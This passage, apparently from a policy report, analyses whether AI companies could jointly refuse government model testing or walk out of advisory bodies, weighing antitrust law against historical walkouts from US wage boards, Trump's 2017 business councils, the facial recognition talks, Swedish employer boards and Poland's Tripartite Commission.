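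A joint refusal to sell the Pentagon models for autonomous weapons would be a harder case. The companies would be giving up revenue, and their motive would be moral, as in Claiborne County. But they would also be suppliers agreeing on terms for dealing with a customer. The free-speech ruling that Anthropic won in August would not settle the question, because it concerned a company acting alone.

### Safety as a defence

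In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. A professional society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites the case as a warning to AI companies, but adds that competitors can lawfully work together if they have the right safeguards.

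Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a plaintiff could describe a joint slowdown in AI development as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX in September allege this kind of harm to paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about how strong that argument is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* sets out three views:

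- John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies' talk of slowing down has put them in a difficult position, because antitrust economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output. They could have proposed shared safety protocols instead and let slower releases follow.
- David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He would defend such agreements as "ancillary restraints", which are limits that competitors accept because a legitimate joint project needs them.
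- Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and formerly the division's second-ranking official, warns that companies could face a case if they agreed not to deploy safety measures, because they would be agreeing not to improve their products.

Their arguments apply to a refusal to be tested, though none of the three was discussing one. Lawrence's defence would be hard to use, since withholding models from testers doesn't obviously help prevent a catastrophe. Alford's warning fits much better, because outside testing is a safety measure.

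Competition officials have mostly said that companies need no antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Amodei had asked only for "a narrow waiver", but by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* adds that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

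Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects other views. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, think existing law is adequate. Kanter said it does not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Stanley Woodward, who oversees the division now, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Under an existing procedure, a company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would challenge the plan.

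Few developers would use that procedure to plan a joint refusal. The department answers to the same president as the testing centre, so the companies would be revealing their plan to the administration that oversees the centre and asking its permission. Approval would also not stop private plaintiffs or the states from suing.

Encouragement from officials is also a weak defence. Some Washington officials sympathised with the lawyers' boycott, and the FTC held that their support would not have excused it. So the White House's request that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree on industry standards would not protect them if they used the resulting meetings to plan a refusal.

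The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on working with competitors in December 2024 and have not replaced them. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to create safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked for more certainty about coordination on safety testing, among other things.

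Others think companies already have enough freedom. The lawyer Evan Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

The closest existing guidance is a 2014 statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department reassured companies sharing technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq cautions that the statement may not cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. The statement would be even less help to companies that agreed to share less information with the government.

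### The European position

EU competition law also treats joint conduct more strictly than individual conduct. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (unrelated to the AI Act's Article 101) bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Officials do not need to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official said in March, about pricing software, that evidence of concerted practices or an exchange of information is enough. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

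A case about diesel cars shows how the rule could apply to AI testing. German carmakers lawfully worked together on exhaust-cleaning technology, but they also agreed not to clean the fumes better than the law required. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, paid nothing. AI developers that agreed to give the AI Office no more access than the AI Act requires would be making a similar agreement, although each could lawfully adopt that policy alone.

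The Commission does not seem inclined to relax these rules for AI. In September its competition chief said competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### An alliance that broke up without a lawsuit

Companies may abandon a joint plan long before a court rules on it. In July 2021 eight large insurers, including AXA, Allianz, Munich Re and Swiss Re, founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance with support from a United Nations agency. Members promised to reach net zero by 2050 for the greenhouse gas emissions associated with the businesses they insured. The alliance grew to about 30 members.

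Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance on 31 March 2023, saying that insurers could do little together on climate without serious antitrust risk. Zurich and Hannover Re left in April. On 15 May the attorneys general of 23 American states wrote to the members, saying that their commitments might break antitrust law and demanding documents. Swiss Re, Allianz, SCOR and AXA, which chaired the alliance, all left the following week, and others soon followed. In July the alliance stopped requiring members to set targets, and in 2024 it closed.

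No attorney general appears to have sued the alliance, so no court decided whether its commitments were illegal. Three insurers had left before the letter, so it sped up a departure already under way. Antitrust may not have been the only reason insurers left, because states also license insurers and many Republican officials opposed corporate climate targets in general. But the insurers' lawyers evidently thought the antitrust risk was serious, and a company could remove most of it by leaving.

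AI developers would face a similar choice. Suppose a successful joint refusal would gain each of three companies $6 million. If a company's lawyers saw a 10% chance of an antitrust judgment costing it $70 million, the expected loss of $7 million would exceed the gain. A letter from a few attorneys general might raise their estimate to 10%.

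## Three union walkouts from US wage boards

American unions can lawfully agree among themselves to withhold labor until they get better terms, because federal law has largely exempted them from antitrust suits since the 1930s. A similar agreement among AI developers would be risky. Three times in the twentieth century, union leaders resigned from a government board over one of its decisions. In 1941 the board collapsed, in 1951 the president rebuilt it to bring the unions back, and in 1972 the president carried on without them.

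All three boards were tripartite, made up of union leaders, employers and members who represented the public. Presidents created them to reduce strikes or slow pay rises, and hoped that workers would accept limits their own leaders had helped to set.

### 1941: the captive mines

In early 1941 the United States was not yet at war, but it was arming itself and Britain, and strikes had stopped work on aircraft and aluminium. In March President Roosevelt created the National Defense Mediation Board, with four members from unions, four from industry and three representing the public. The board could mediate disputes and publish recommendations, but neither side had to accept them.

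The board did well for eight months. Its chairman recalled in *Reminiscences on the National Defense Mediation Board* (Davis 1956) that in March the workers in every case it received were on strike, and that by October all of them were at work. *Problems and Policies of Dispute Settlement and Wage Stabilization* (Chalmers and Derber 1950), a study published by the Labor Department, counts 86 cases the board concluded. The board mediated 45, and both sides accepted its recommendation in 37 of the other 41. The study gives much of the credit to the union and employer members, who knew what their own side would accept and pressed it to agree. Several contributors had worked for the board's wartime successor, so they had some reason to think well of the system.

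The union members came from two rival federations. The American Federation of Labor (AFL) was the older of the two and was strongest in the skilled trades. The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) had broken away in the 1930s to organise whole industries, such as steel and cars.

The board broke down over a dispute about "captive" mines, which steel companies owned to supply their own furnaces. The United Mine Workers, a CIO union led by John L. Lewis, wanted a union shop, in which every miner would have to join the union. Commercial mines had already agreed to one. About 95% of the 53,000 miners at captive mines already belonged to the union, so a union shop would have added fewer than 3,000 members. But the steel companies feared that the union would demand the same in their mills, and CIO leaders feared that employers would use the emergency to stop unions from growing.

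In November the board voted 9–2 against the union, with only Philip Murray, the CIO's president, and Thomas Kennedy of the Mine Workers voting in favour. TIME reported that both AFL members voted with the employers and the public members. Murray and Kennedy resigned, and CIO unions withdrew all their cases. TIME's *New Mediation Board* described a board with no work to do and members who had gone fishing. This was slightly exaggerated, because the board still took some new cases that involved no CIO union.

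The miners got their clause by striking. The captive mines were idle by 17 November, and about 130,000 commercial miners also walked out. *Strike Ends*, a newspaper report of the time, warned that a large new steel works with 4,400 employees would close within 48 hours for lack of fuel. Preis (1941), who wrote for the Trotskyist press and sympathised with the strikers, says the army had 50,000 soldiers ready to break the strike. According to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Mines Idle* (1941), Lewis replied that soldiers "are not going to mine coal".

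*Coal Strike Off* reported that on 22 November Lewis accepted Roosevelt's proposal of binding arbitration, which he had rejected three days earlier. Chalmers and Derber say the stoppage lasted only two days, which does not fit these newspaper dates. The deciding arbitrator was John Steelman, who had until then headed the government's Conciliation Service. He ruled for the union on 7 December, the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

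### What leaving the board cost the CIO

The CIO's convention endorsed the resignations (Gisborne Herald's *Call to Miners* (1941)), but they soon caused trouble for the federation's other unions, which could no longer take disputes to the board. Most of these unions were reluctant to strike while the country was preparing for war. Congress was also becoming less patient, and the House had passed a bill that would have required a cooling-off period and a majority vote of the workers before any strike.

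Murray therefore wrote to Roosevelt before Pearl Harbor, offering to come back if the board reaffirmed that its past decisions set no precedent and if AFL and CIO members stopped voting on each other's cases. These requests were small, even though the CIO had just brought the board to a halt.

The attack on Pearl Harbor made the offer moot. Union and business leaders met on 17 December and promised no strikes or lockouts during the war. In January Roosevelt replaced the old board with the National War Labor Board, which had the same structure plus one more public member. This time the two sides had agreed beforehand to obey the board's decisions. The unions therefore had less freedom than under the board the CIO had left, but they accepted this because of the war, not the walkout.

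Chalmers and Derber conclude that the chance to withdraw gave each side "a genuine veto power", but one that it could use only at a considerable sacrifice. They give several reasons why union leaders would hesitate to use it:

- The public would think it unpatriotic to leave during an emergency.
- Unions that feel unable to strike need a board to settle their disputes.
- Leaders cannot walk out again unless they have returned in the meantime.
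- The government would probably set up another board with similar or greater powers, and might give the unions no seats on it.

The last of these came half true in 1942, since the new board had greater powers but kept its union seats.

### 1951: ten weeks away

After China entered the Korean War in autumn 1950, Americans started hoarding goods and prices jumped. On 26 January 1951 the government froze wages and prices. A nine-member Wage Stabilization Board, with three members each from the unions, business and the public, then had to decide how far wages could rise.

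The unions were better prepared than in 1941. In December the AFL, the CIO, the railway unions and the machinists' union had formed a United Labor Policy Committee to bargain jointly with the government.

In mid-February the board's business members proposed letting wages rise 8% above their January 1950 level, counting fringe benefits such as pensions. The public members persuaded them to accept 10%, with a review in the spring. The union members wanted 12% with fringe benefits on top, which made the gap wider than two percentage points. If a worker earned $1.50 an hour and the employer also wanted to improve the pension by 4 cents an hour, the whole package could be worth 15 cents under the 10% limit and 22 cents under the unions' proposal, 18 in wages and 4 in pension.

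According to TIME, the committee followed the talks from a nearby headquarters and told the union members not to give way. The members lost by 6 votes to 3 and resigned that night. On 28 February the committee pulled its people out of every other defence agency. The Office Employes International Union (1951) dated this withdrawal to 15 February, but a note to a presidential press conference published by the Truman Library (1951) gives 28 February.

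The unions said big business was running the defence programme, especially through its director, Charles E. Wilson, a former head of General Electric. They objected that wages were frozen while rents and profits rose, and they wanted higher taxes on the rich and a wage board with the power to settle labour disputes. Wilson said of the unions, "I'm damned if I know what they want" (TIME's *Mobilization Deadlock*). He had a motive to sound baffled, but the unions had so many complaints that it was hard for officials to know what would end the walkout.

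Some unions backed their leaders by striking or threatening to. About 70,000 woollen workers in 160 mills stopped work at once, and James Carey, who led the electrical workers, threatened a strike at General Electric. But most of the pressure was political. The Charlotte Labor Journal (1951) reported that 700 delegates from the AFL, the CIO and the rail unions unanimously adopted a plan to visit members of Congress, publicise their voting records and set up local consumer committees.

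Truman told reporters on 1 March that he had no plan to replace Wilson. But he needed the unions' cooperation, and TIME thought labour "was bound to win", with only the terms left to settle. On 17 April an advisory board that included Philip Murray recommended a new wage board. Truman created it four days later, and on 30 April the committee voted to send its representatives back.

| What the unions wanted | What they had on 30 April 1951 |
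|---|---|
| A 12% limit, not counting fringe benefits | The 10% limit, with an exception for cost-of-living rises |
| Full partnership in running the defence programme | Seats on a new National Advisory Board on Mobilization Policy, which could report to the president |
| A wage board that could settle disputes | A board that could recommend terms, or impose them if both sides had agreed to obey |
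| Less control by big business | Wilson still in charge, and head of the new advisory board |
| Tighter price and rent controls, higher taxes on the rich, cheap housing, a law against job discrimination | Little or nothing |

*Executive Order 10233* (Truman Library) gave the rebuilt board 18 members, six each from the unions, the employers and the public. The unions went from three seats to six but still held a third, so the employers and public members could outvote them as before. More importantly, the order gave the board power over disputes, which the old board had lacked. The president could now send it any dispute that seriously threatened defence production.

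### Was it a poor bargain?

*Labor Leaders' Return to Washington Window-Dressing* (1951), published in the Trotskyist magazine *Fourth International*, called the deal a "rotten compromise". It counted ten demands. The union leaders had stressed the eight about the economy and discrimination, including prices, taxes, rents and housing, but they went back after getting limited concessions on the other two, which were about labour's own role in government. The article argued that the leaders mainly wanted recognition as statesmen, and that the new board's power over disputes was worth little because it could only advise.

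The magazine wanted workers to abandon the Democrats and form their own party, so it had a reason to describe the deal as a betrayal. But the committee's own statement on returning, which the Office Employes International Union printed, comes close to the magazine's account of the results. In it, the committee admitted that "the cards are still stacked against the consumer public" and listed a change to the "inflexible" wage formula among its next goals. The unions also suffered a setback on prices in July, when Congress passed an amendment that entitled companies to raise prices to cover higher costs. Truman disliked the amendment but signed it.

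The magazine was less accurate about the power over disputes. In December 1951 Truman sent the board a dispute between the steelworkers and their employers. Connexions' *1952 steel strike* recounts that in March 1952 the board recommended pay rises totalling 17.5 cents an hour and, to the employers' horror, a union shop. The vote was 12–6, with all the employer members opposed. The public members, who had voted with business in 1951, this time voted with labour. The unions' extra seats did not affect the result, because their share of the board was still a third.

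Even so, the board's recommendations worked only if employers accepted them, and the steel companies refused. Truman seized the mills, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, and the steelworkers had to strike for 53 days to win most of what they wanted. That summer Congress took away the board's power over disputes, which had been the unions' main gain from the walkout and had lasted about 15 months.

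Their alliance lasted only eight months. On 28 August 1951 the AFL left the joint committee, saying that it had largely achieved its purpose and that the two federations should now merge. Murray called the break-up "regrettable", according to the Office Employes International Union. Connexions dates the break-up to 14 August. The federations had jointly demanded a bigger part in government, but Connexions adds that AFL officials seemed to think the CIO was getting more than its share of government posts.

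### 1972: Meany leaves the Pay Board

By 1971 the AFL and the CIO had merged. That August President Nixon, who had few allies in the unions, froze wages and prices to curb inflation. From November, pay rises needed the approval of a Pay Board with five members each from unions, business and the public. The board's standard was 5.5% a year.

The following March the board considered a contract that gave West Coast dockworkers a rise of more than 20%. George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, supported it. The board cut the rise to just under 15%, which was still well over twice its standard. Meany, I. W. Abel of the steelworkers and Floyd Smith of the machinists resigned on 22 March, and Leonard Woodcock of the car workers followed the next day. Frank Fitzsimmons, president of the Teamsters, a union made up mostly of lorry drivers, stayed.

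The car workers and the Teamsters were outside the AFL-CIO, so Meany could not order them to leave. Fitzsimmons also had reason to stay on good terms with the White House. Three months earlier, Nixon had released his predecessor, Jimmy Hoffa, from prison on the condition that Hoffa stay out of union office until 1980, a condition that removed Fitzsimmons's most dangerous rival.

Press' *U.S. Pay Board* (1972), carrying a Reuters report, said that officials had admitted the board would be meaningless without labour's support. Nixon nevertheless announced on 23 March that it would continue as "a single public unit", pointing out that the AFL-CIO represented only 17% of the country's 80 million wage earners (Nixon (1972), in *Remarks About the Resignation of George Meany From the Pay Board*). The new board had five public members, one business member and Fitzsimmons for labour.

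Pay rises slowed in the following months. According to the Labor Department, the average first-year rise in large union contracts fell from 11.6% in 1971 to 7.3% in 1972 and 5.8% in 1973. The board was not the only cause, because many unions had just won big rises to catch up with earlier inflation, and prices were also rising more slowly. But there is no sign in these figures that Meany's departure broke the wage controls. Unions also did not strike in protest on any large scale. About 27 million working days were lost to strikes in 1972, compared with about 47 million the year before.

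Nixon abolished the Pay Board in January 1973, when he relaxed the controls. He also set up a committee of union and business leaders to advise on the remaining controls, and appointed Meany to it. Its main official contact was John Dunlop, an economist who had been a public member of Truman's board during the 1951 walkout. Meany had been without an official role in wage policy for about ten months, during which he was free to criticise the controls without having to answer for them.

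### Why the results differed

| | 1941 | 1951 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 11 members, could only recommend | 9 members, set limits on pay rises | 15 members, could cut pay rises |
| Decision that set off the walkout | 9–2 against a union shop | 6–3 for a 10% limit | A cut in the dockworkers' rise |
| Union members who left | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Strikes at the time | About 183,000 miners | 70,000 woollen workers; others threatened | None of any size in support |
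| What happened to the board | Stalled; replaced two months later | Rebuilt in two months | Continued for ten months |
| What the unions got | The union shop, through the strike | More seats and a say in disputes | Nothing immediate |

Unity helped in 1951, when every union leader left the board and it no longer looked tripartite. In 1972 Fitzsimmons stayed on, which let Nixon say that labour was still represented. But unity cannot have been essential, because the miners won in 1941 even after the AFL had voted against them, since they could shut down steel production by themselves.

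The power to strike mattered most when the government urgently needed what the strikers produced. Roosevelt needed coal to make steel for weapons, and there were no spare miners to dig it. Truman was rearming for Korea and feared a wider war. In 1972, by contrast, the government wanted lower inflation, and a strike for higher pay would have given Nixon a chance to blame the unions for rising prices.

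The boards also depended on their union members to different degrees. The 1941 board had no powers, so it could do almost nothing about a union that would not talk to it. Nixon's board enforced a rule that bound workers whether or not their leaders had a seat. Truman's wage board fell between these two. His officials could probably have run the wage controls without the unions, although journalists wrote as if his whole programme against inflation would fail without them. The officials did run the controls themselves in December 1952, after the business members had resigned, when Truman (1952) approved a plan for his economic stabilisation chief to administer them directly until the board could resume.

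Truman seems to have brought the unions back in 1951 partly by choice. Union members were a large part of the Democratic vote, and he wanted their leaders to help persuade the public to accept the controls. By December 1952 he had five weeks left in office and no election to win. Nixon had never relied on the AFL-CIO, and in 1972 he could gain votes by accusing Meany of walking off the job.

Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, especially as several changed at once. They may also give a misleading picture of the unions' power. Chalmers and Derber say that the public members of the wartime boards kept the risk of a walkout in mind and looked for decisions that both sides could accept. If so, the threat worked best when the unions didn't have to carry it out, and the three walkouts are occasions when it had already failed.

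### Whether an AI developer could do the same

An AI developer that leaves a council cannot stop production the way the miners did. If OpenAI resigned from every advisory body, officials would lose some advice, but hospitals and banks would still use its models. The closest thing to a strike would be a developer switching off its services. With more than a billion people using AI, a week without the leading models would disrupt many businesses, and the government would have to respond.

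But the developer would be hurt too, and for longer than the striking miners were. The miners lost a few days' wages and went back to the same jobs. Customers who lost their AI service for a week would move to a rival or an open-weight model, and many would not return. If the three leading developers switched off together to prevent this, they would face an antitrust risk that unions do not. The government might also take control. It seized three workplaces while the 1941 board was operating, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

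Withholding unreleased models from testers is cheaper for developers than a shutdown, but it puts much less pressure on officials. The coal strike was days from closing a steel works, and everyone could see why. If developers stopped submitting models, nothing would visibly go wrong at first. A testing institute would stop producing warnings, and nobody would know which warnings it had missed. The pressure would come later, after an accident, and would probably fall on the developers who had refused.

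The unions were also useful to their boards because leaders such as Murray could help persuade workers in hundreds of factories to accept a settlement. A developer's chief executive can commit only one company, and officials who want six companies to agree can ask each one directly, as the White House did with its accord in September, without needing a council.

The comparison works better for the kind of body involved. The American testing centre resembles the 1941 board, which also relied on voluntary cooperation. The EU's AI Office is more like Nixon's Pay Board, because the AI Act would still bind companies that walked out of its taskforce. A joint refusal could therefore do much more damage at first in Washington than in Brussels. Congress and the president would then decide whether to replace the centre with something stronger, as Roosevelt did with the 1941 board. President Trump opposes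 robust regulation, but Roosevelt's replacement board got its binding powers within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, which few had expected.

The 1951 settlement suggests what officials might offer to get developers back. Truman could add seats and create an advisory board much more easily than he could change prices or taxes, so the unions mostly got seats. That kind of offer would be less useful to developers, who can already telephone the president and help draft the commitments they sign, so officials would have to offer them a change in the rules themselves. A small change, such as a shorter review, would be easy to grant. The unions' experience suggests that developers should ask for only one or two changes of that sort, because a list of ten would let officials grant the easiest and announce that the dispute was over.

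## When employers, chief executives and campaign groups walked out

Most groups that leave a government body can't shut anything down, as the miners of 1941 could with the steel mills. Since 1991, Swedish employers, Polish unions, and American privacy groups, chief executives and paediatricians have all walked out of such bodies without striking. The Polish unions could strike over pay, but they were protesting against a new law, and Polish law doesn't allow strikes for that purpose.

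A walkout can end a body or damage its reputation without getting the people who left what they wanted. The chief executives ended two councils in a week but changed almost no policy.

### Trump's business councils, 2017

President Trump began his first term with two councils of business leaders. The Strategic and Policy Forum, led by Stephen Schwarzman of the investment firm Blackstone, advised him on the economy. The Manufacturing Jobs Initiative, usually called the manufacturing council, advised him on factory jobs.

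Travis Kalanick of Uber quit the forum in February over Trump's immigration order. In June, Elon Musk quit both councils and Bob Iger of Disney quit the forum because Trump was withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement. Both councils continued without them, and Trump kept both policies.

On Saturday 12 August, white supremacists rallied in Charlottesville, Virginia, and a man drove a car into a group of counter-protesters, killing a woman. Trump blamed "many sides" for the violence. KQED's *Trump Disbands 2 Business Advisory Councils After String of Resignations* gives the order in which members of the manufacturing council then left:

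- On Monday Kenneth Frazier of the drug company Merck resigned first. Trump responded online that Frazier would now have more time to lower "ripoff drug prices". Kevin Plank of Under Armour and Brian Krzanich of Intel followed later that day.
- On Tuesday Scott Paul of the Alliance for American Manufacturing left, as did Richard Trumka, who held George Meany's old job as president of the AFL-CIO, and his colleague Thea Lee. Trump called those who had left "grandstanders" and said he had many people to take their place.
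- On Wednesday Inge Thulin of 3M and Denise Morrison of Campbell Soup left.

The Hill's *Trump disbands economic councils as CEOs flee* (2017) counted 11 departures from Trump's two economic councils since February, eight of them in three days. Trump announced that he was ending both "rather than putting pressure on the businesspeople".

The forum's members acted before Trump did. Schwarzman held a conference call that morning to find out who would stay. Most said they would leave, so they agreed to disband and tell the White House. Fortune's *President Trump’s Council of CEOs Is Disbanding* (2017) reports that Trump made his announcement less than an hour after news of the plan got out. The account of the call relies on an unnamed person, but the forum's own statement also said that the group was breaking up. No member had to go first, because the call let each of them learn what the others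 would do before committing.

The earlier departures had not led others to leave, because few other members cared enough about immigration or the climate agreement to give up a seat. After Charlottesville, they all had the same reason to leave in the same week. Some members told CNBC that their employees and customers were so angry that they had little choice, and one said there "really was nothing to debate", according to GeekWire. That anger evidently worried the other members more than Trump's mockery of Frazier.

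The resignations had little effect on policy. Trump condemned racist groups by name a few hours after Frazier left, but Republican politicians were also pressing him to do so, and the next day he again blamed both sides. The executives gave up little by leaving, because the manufacturing council had not met since February. The Hill expected the rift to hinder Trump's economic plans, but in December Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. Two years later neither council had returned, but the chief executives of IBM and Walmart, who had both sat on the forum, were again advising the White House on a new board about workers' skills.

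Trump's announcement did not mention a third body, the American Technology Council. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Tim Cook of Apple had attended one of its meetings in June, but its members were all officials, so none of the three had a seat to resign. AI developers also have no seats on the Super Intelligence Force, so they can decline an invitation or stop reporting incidents, but they cannot resign.

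### The facial recognition talks, 2015

Two years before Charlottesville, nine privacy and consumer groups walked out of talks on a voluntary code for the commercial use of facial recognition, and the remaining participants finished the work without them. In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, had invited companies and campaigners to write the code. The groups that left, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wanted companies to get people's permission before identifying them by their faces.

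After 16 months of talks, the groups tried an extreme example. A woman is walking down a public street, and a company she has never heard of wants to identify her by her face. The groups asked whether the company should need her permission, and no company or trade association in the talks would say yes. In mid-June 2015 the nine groups jointly announced that they were leaving.

The agency said it was disappointed and continued without them. In June 2016 the remaining participants, most of them from industry, agreed on a code that encouraged companies to tell people about facial recognition but did not require their consent. A year later the code was still voluntary, and Congress had passed no law on the subject. The walkout got the groups' objection into the newspapers, but it also removed from the talks the people who had been arguing for a stricter code.

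The agency could manage without the campaigners because only companies would have to carry out the code. If the companies had left instead, the campaigners could have written a strict code that nobody followed. AI developers are in the same position as those companies when officials want them to sign something. One example is the EU Code of Practice, whose drafters weakened the text partly to keep developers involved.

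The groups did better by other means. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before collecting face scans. Facebook users sued under it in 2015, and the company eventually paid $650 million to settle. Leaving also did not shut the groups out of later talks. One of the nine, the Center for Democracy & Technology, took part in the same agency's next project, a privacy code for drones, and endorsed the result in May 2016.

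### The Swedish employers, 1991

The Swedish Employers' Confederation had sat on the boards of state agencies for most of the twentieth century, and Rothstein's voting study found that its representatives hardly ever opposed a bigger budget. In 1991 it withdrew all but a few of them, several thousand people according to Blom-Hansen's *Still Corporatism in Scandinavia* (2000).

The confederation had prepared its departure slowly. In 1985 it came out against giving interest groups seats on agency boards, but it left only two boards, those for the prison service and crime prevention, which mattered little to employers. In September 1990 its board asked for a plan to leave the rest, and it took the final decision on 24 January 1991. The last representatives left at the end of that year, according to *Revolutionären på Blasieholmen*, a tribute to the confederation's chairman by Fröroth, a member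 of its staff. The confederation kept its seats on the labour and insurance courts and on the boards of the state pension funds.

The Social Democrats, the unions' political allies, were in government when the confederation decided to leave, but they lost the election that September. The new centre-right government argued that the unions had lost their main counterpart, and in 1992 parliament ended union representation on the boards that the employers had left. Politicians took most of the places. That July the government gave the jobs agency an advisory committee, and the confederation accepted a seat on it. Within two years of the decision, unions and employers could still advise the agency, but neither had a vote. The 1992 rule was still in force at least 11 years later, when the political scientist Joakim Johansson wrote about it.

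The confederation's chairman, Ulf Laurin, defended the decision on principle, saying that the boards blurred the government's responsibility for its own decisions and that interest groups had used them to win benefits at the public's expense. Researchers disagree about what else motivated the decision.

Bergström (1997), in *Korporatismens död* (The Death of Corporatism), argues that the state more or less forced the employers out. In his account, the confederation had lent its approval to public policy in return for influence, and the state stopped keeping its side of the bargain. He points to changes at the agency for jobs:

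- From July 1986 its board lost its say over appointments and some individual cases. It gained the power to set general goals, which made compromise harder, because the two sides could often agree on a case but not on a philosophy.
- From 1989 it no longer decided important regulations, and the agency's director could not refer other matters to it.
- Public-sector employers received seats. Many of their representatives on the regional boards were Social Democratic councillors, so the private employers were more likely to lose a vote.

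Bergström also notes that the confederation left the least important boards first and stayed on bodies that had kept their powers, such as the labour court. In his view, its ideology made leaving easier for it than for the unions but did not cause it to leave.

Johansson, in *Undermining corporatism*, studied the confederation's archives and found a plan by two mid-level officials, Lars-Göran Redbrandt and Lennart Grafström, who had been writing papers against the boards since the early 1980s. One paper from 1984 argued that the employers' presence legitimised the unions' seats. If the employers left, the unions would probably have to leave too, and influence would then depend on lobbying and publicity, where the employers thought they had the advantage. Redbrandt later compared the boards to a three-legged stool, on which you can balance only briefly after sawing off a leg.

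For years these officials were a minority. Johansson's thesis, *SAF och den svenska modellen*, concludes that they, rather than the leadership, started the change. They got their way after Laurin became chairman in 1989 and Göran Tunhammar became president the next year. In 1990 Redbrandt wrote to the confederation's board that years of public argument had not worked and that it ought to "harden our approach". The confederation had also planned to stay in touch with any businesspeople the government appointed to the boards as individuals, and to invite them to discussions.

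The 1984 papers are the best evidence for the strategic explanation, since the officials wrote them before the agency's board lost any of its powers and so cannot have been reacting to that loss. But Bergström's account helps explain why so many doubters in the confederation let the withdrawal go ahead, because giving up seats is easier to accept when they matter less each year. Even Bergström, who rejects the strategic explanation overall, lists weakening the unions among the reasons the confederation gave.

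The employers' confederation took a risk by walking out in January 1991, because a Social Democratic government could have filled the empty places with other businesspeople or kept the unions on without the employers. The confederation got the result it wanted in large part because, eight months later, voters elected a government that agreed with it.

After the change the two sides negotiated less. According to interviews that Blom-Hansen summarises, they stated their positions on the new advisory committee instead of working out compromises, and representatives found it harder to get their own organisations to take the work seriously. The government still consulted them. Hoefer surveyed welfare policy federations, which, like the Employers' Confederation, have other organisations as members. The share that said the government regularly consulted them rose from 88% in 1986 to 94% in 1994,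 while the share in frequent contact with their main agency fell from 80% to 71%. With only about 20 federations in each survey, both changes could be chance.

The employers also went back when it suited them, joining a new government commission on labour law in 1995. The confederation's vice-president called it "corporatism in full bloom" but said the organisation had to be pragmatic (quoted by Bergström).

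### The Polish unions, 2013

Poland's Tripartite Commission brought together the government, employers and three union federations: Solidarity, the OPZZ and the Trade Unions Forum. In 2012 the government raised the pension age to 67 for both men and women over the unions' objections. In 2013 it proposed letting employers average working hours over up to 12 months instead of the usual four. A factory could then schedule six-day weeks in a busy season and four-day weeks in a quiet one without paying overtime.

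On 26 June 2013 all three federations suspended their participation. They wanted the government to drop the working-time change and dismiss the labour minister, who chaired the commission. The employers' organisations stayed. The government went ahead, parliament passed the law within weeks, and the minister kept his job. In September about 100,000 people marched through Warsaw, but the law did not change.

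The walkout stopped the commission from working. Every year the commission had tried to agree on the minimum wage, and if it failed, the government set the figure itself. With the unions gone, the government set the figure for 2014 and 2015 without the appearance of agreement.

While they were away, the unions drafted a replacement for the commission and then negotiated the text with the employers. In July 2015, two years after the walkout, parliament created the Social Dialogue Council. The commission's chair had always been a government appointee, but the council's chair rotates each year among the unions, employers and government. The president, not the prime minister, appoints the council's members, and unions and employers can jointly propose laws. Piotr Duda, the leader of Solidarity, became its first chair.

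In one sense the Polish unions did win a demand, so a walkout can apparently do more than break things, but the demand was about the commission itself. The working-time law that set off the walkout stayed in force, and so did the higher pension age, until a new government took office in late 2015. That government restored the old pension ages from October 2017. Solidarity helped bring this about by supporting Andrzej Duda's presidential campaign in May 2015 in return for a promise on pensions, which it could have done without leaving the commission.

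American unions had a similar result in 1951, when they won more seats and a say in disputes but little change on prices. A government can easily redesign a council, and it may want to, because it cannot use a council without unions to show that unions agree. But a new working-time law would have meant giving up a policy that both the government and employers wanted.

### The paediatricians and the vaccine committee, 2025

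Unlike the other groups, the American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents children's doctors, both left an official body and offered the public its own version of what the body produced.

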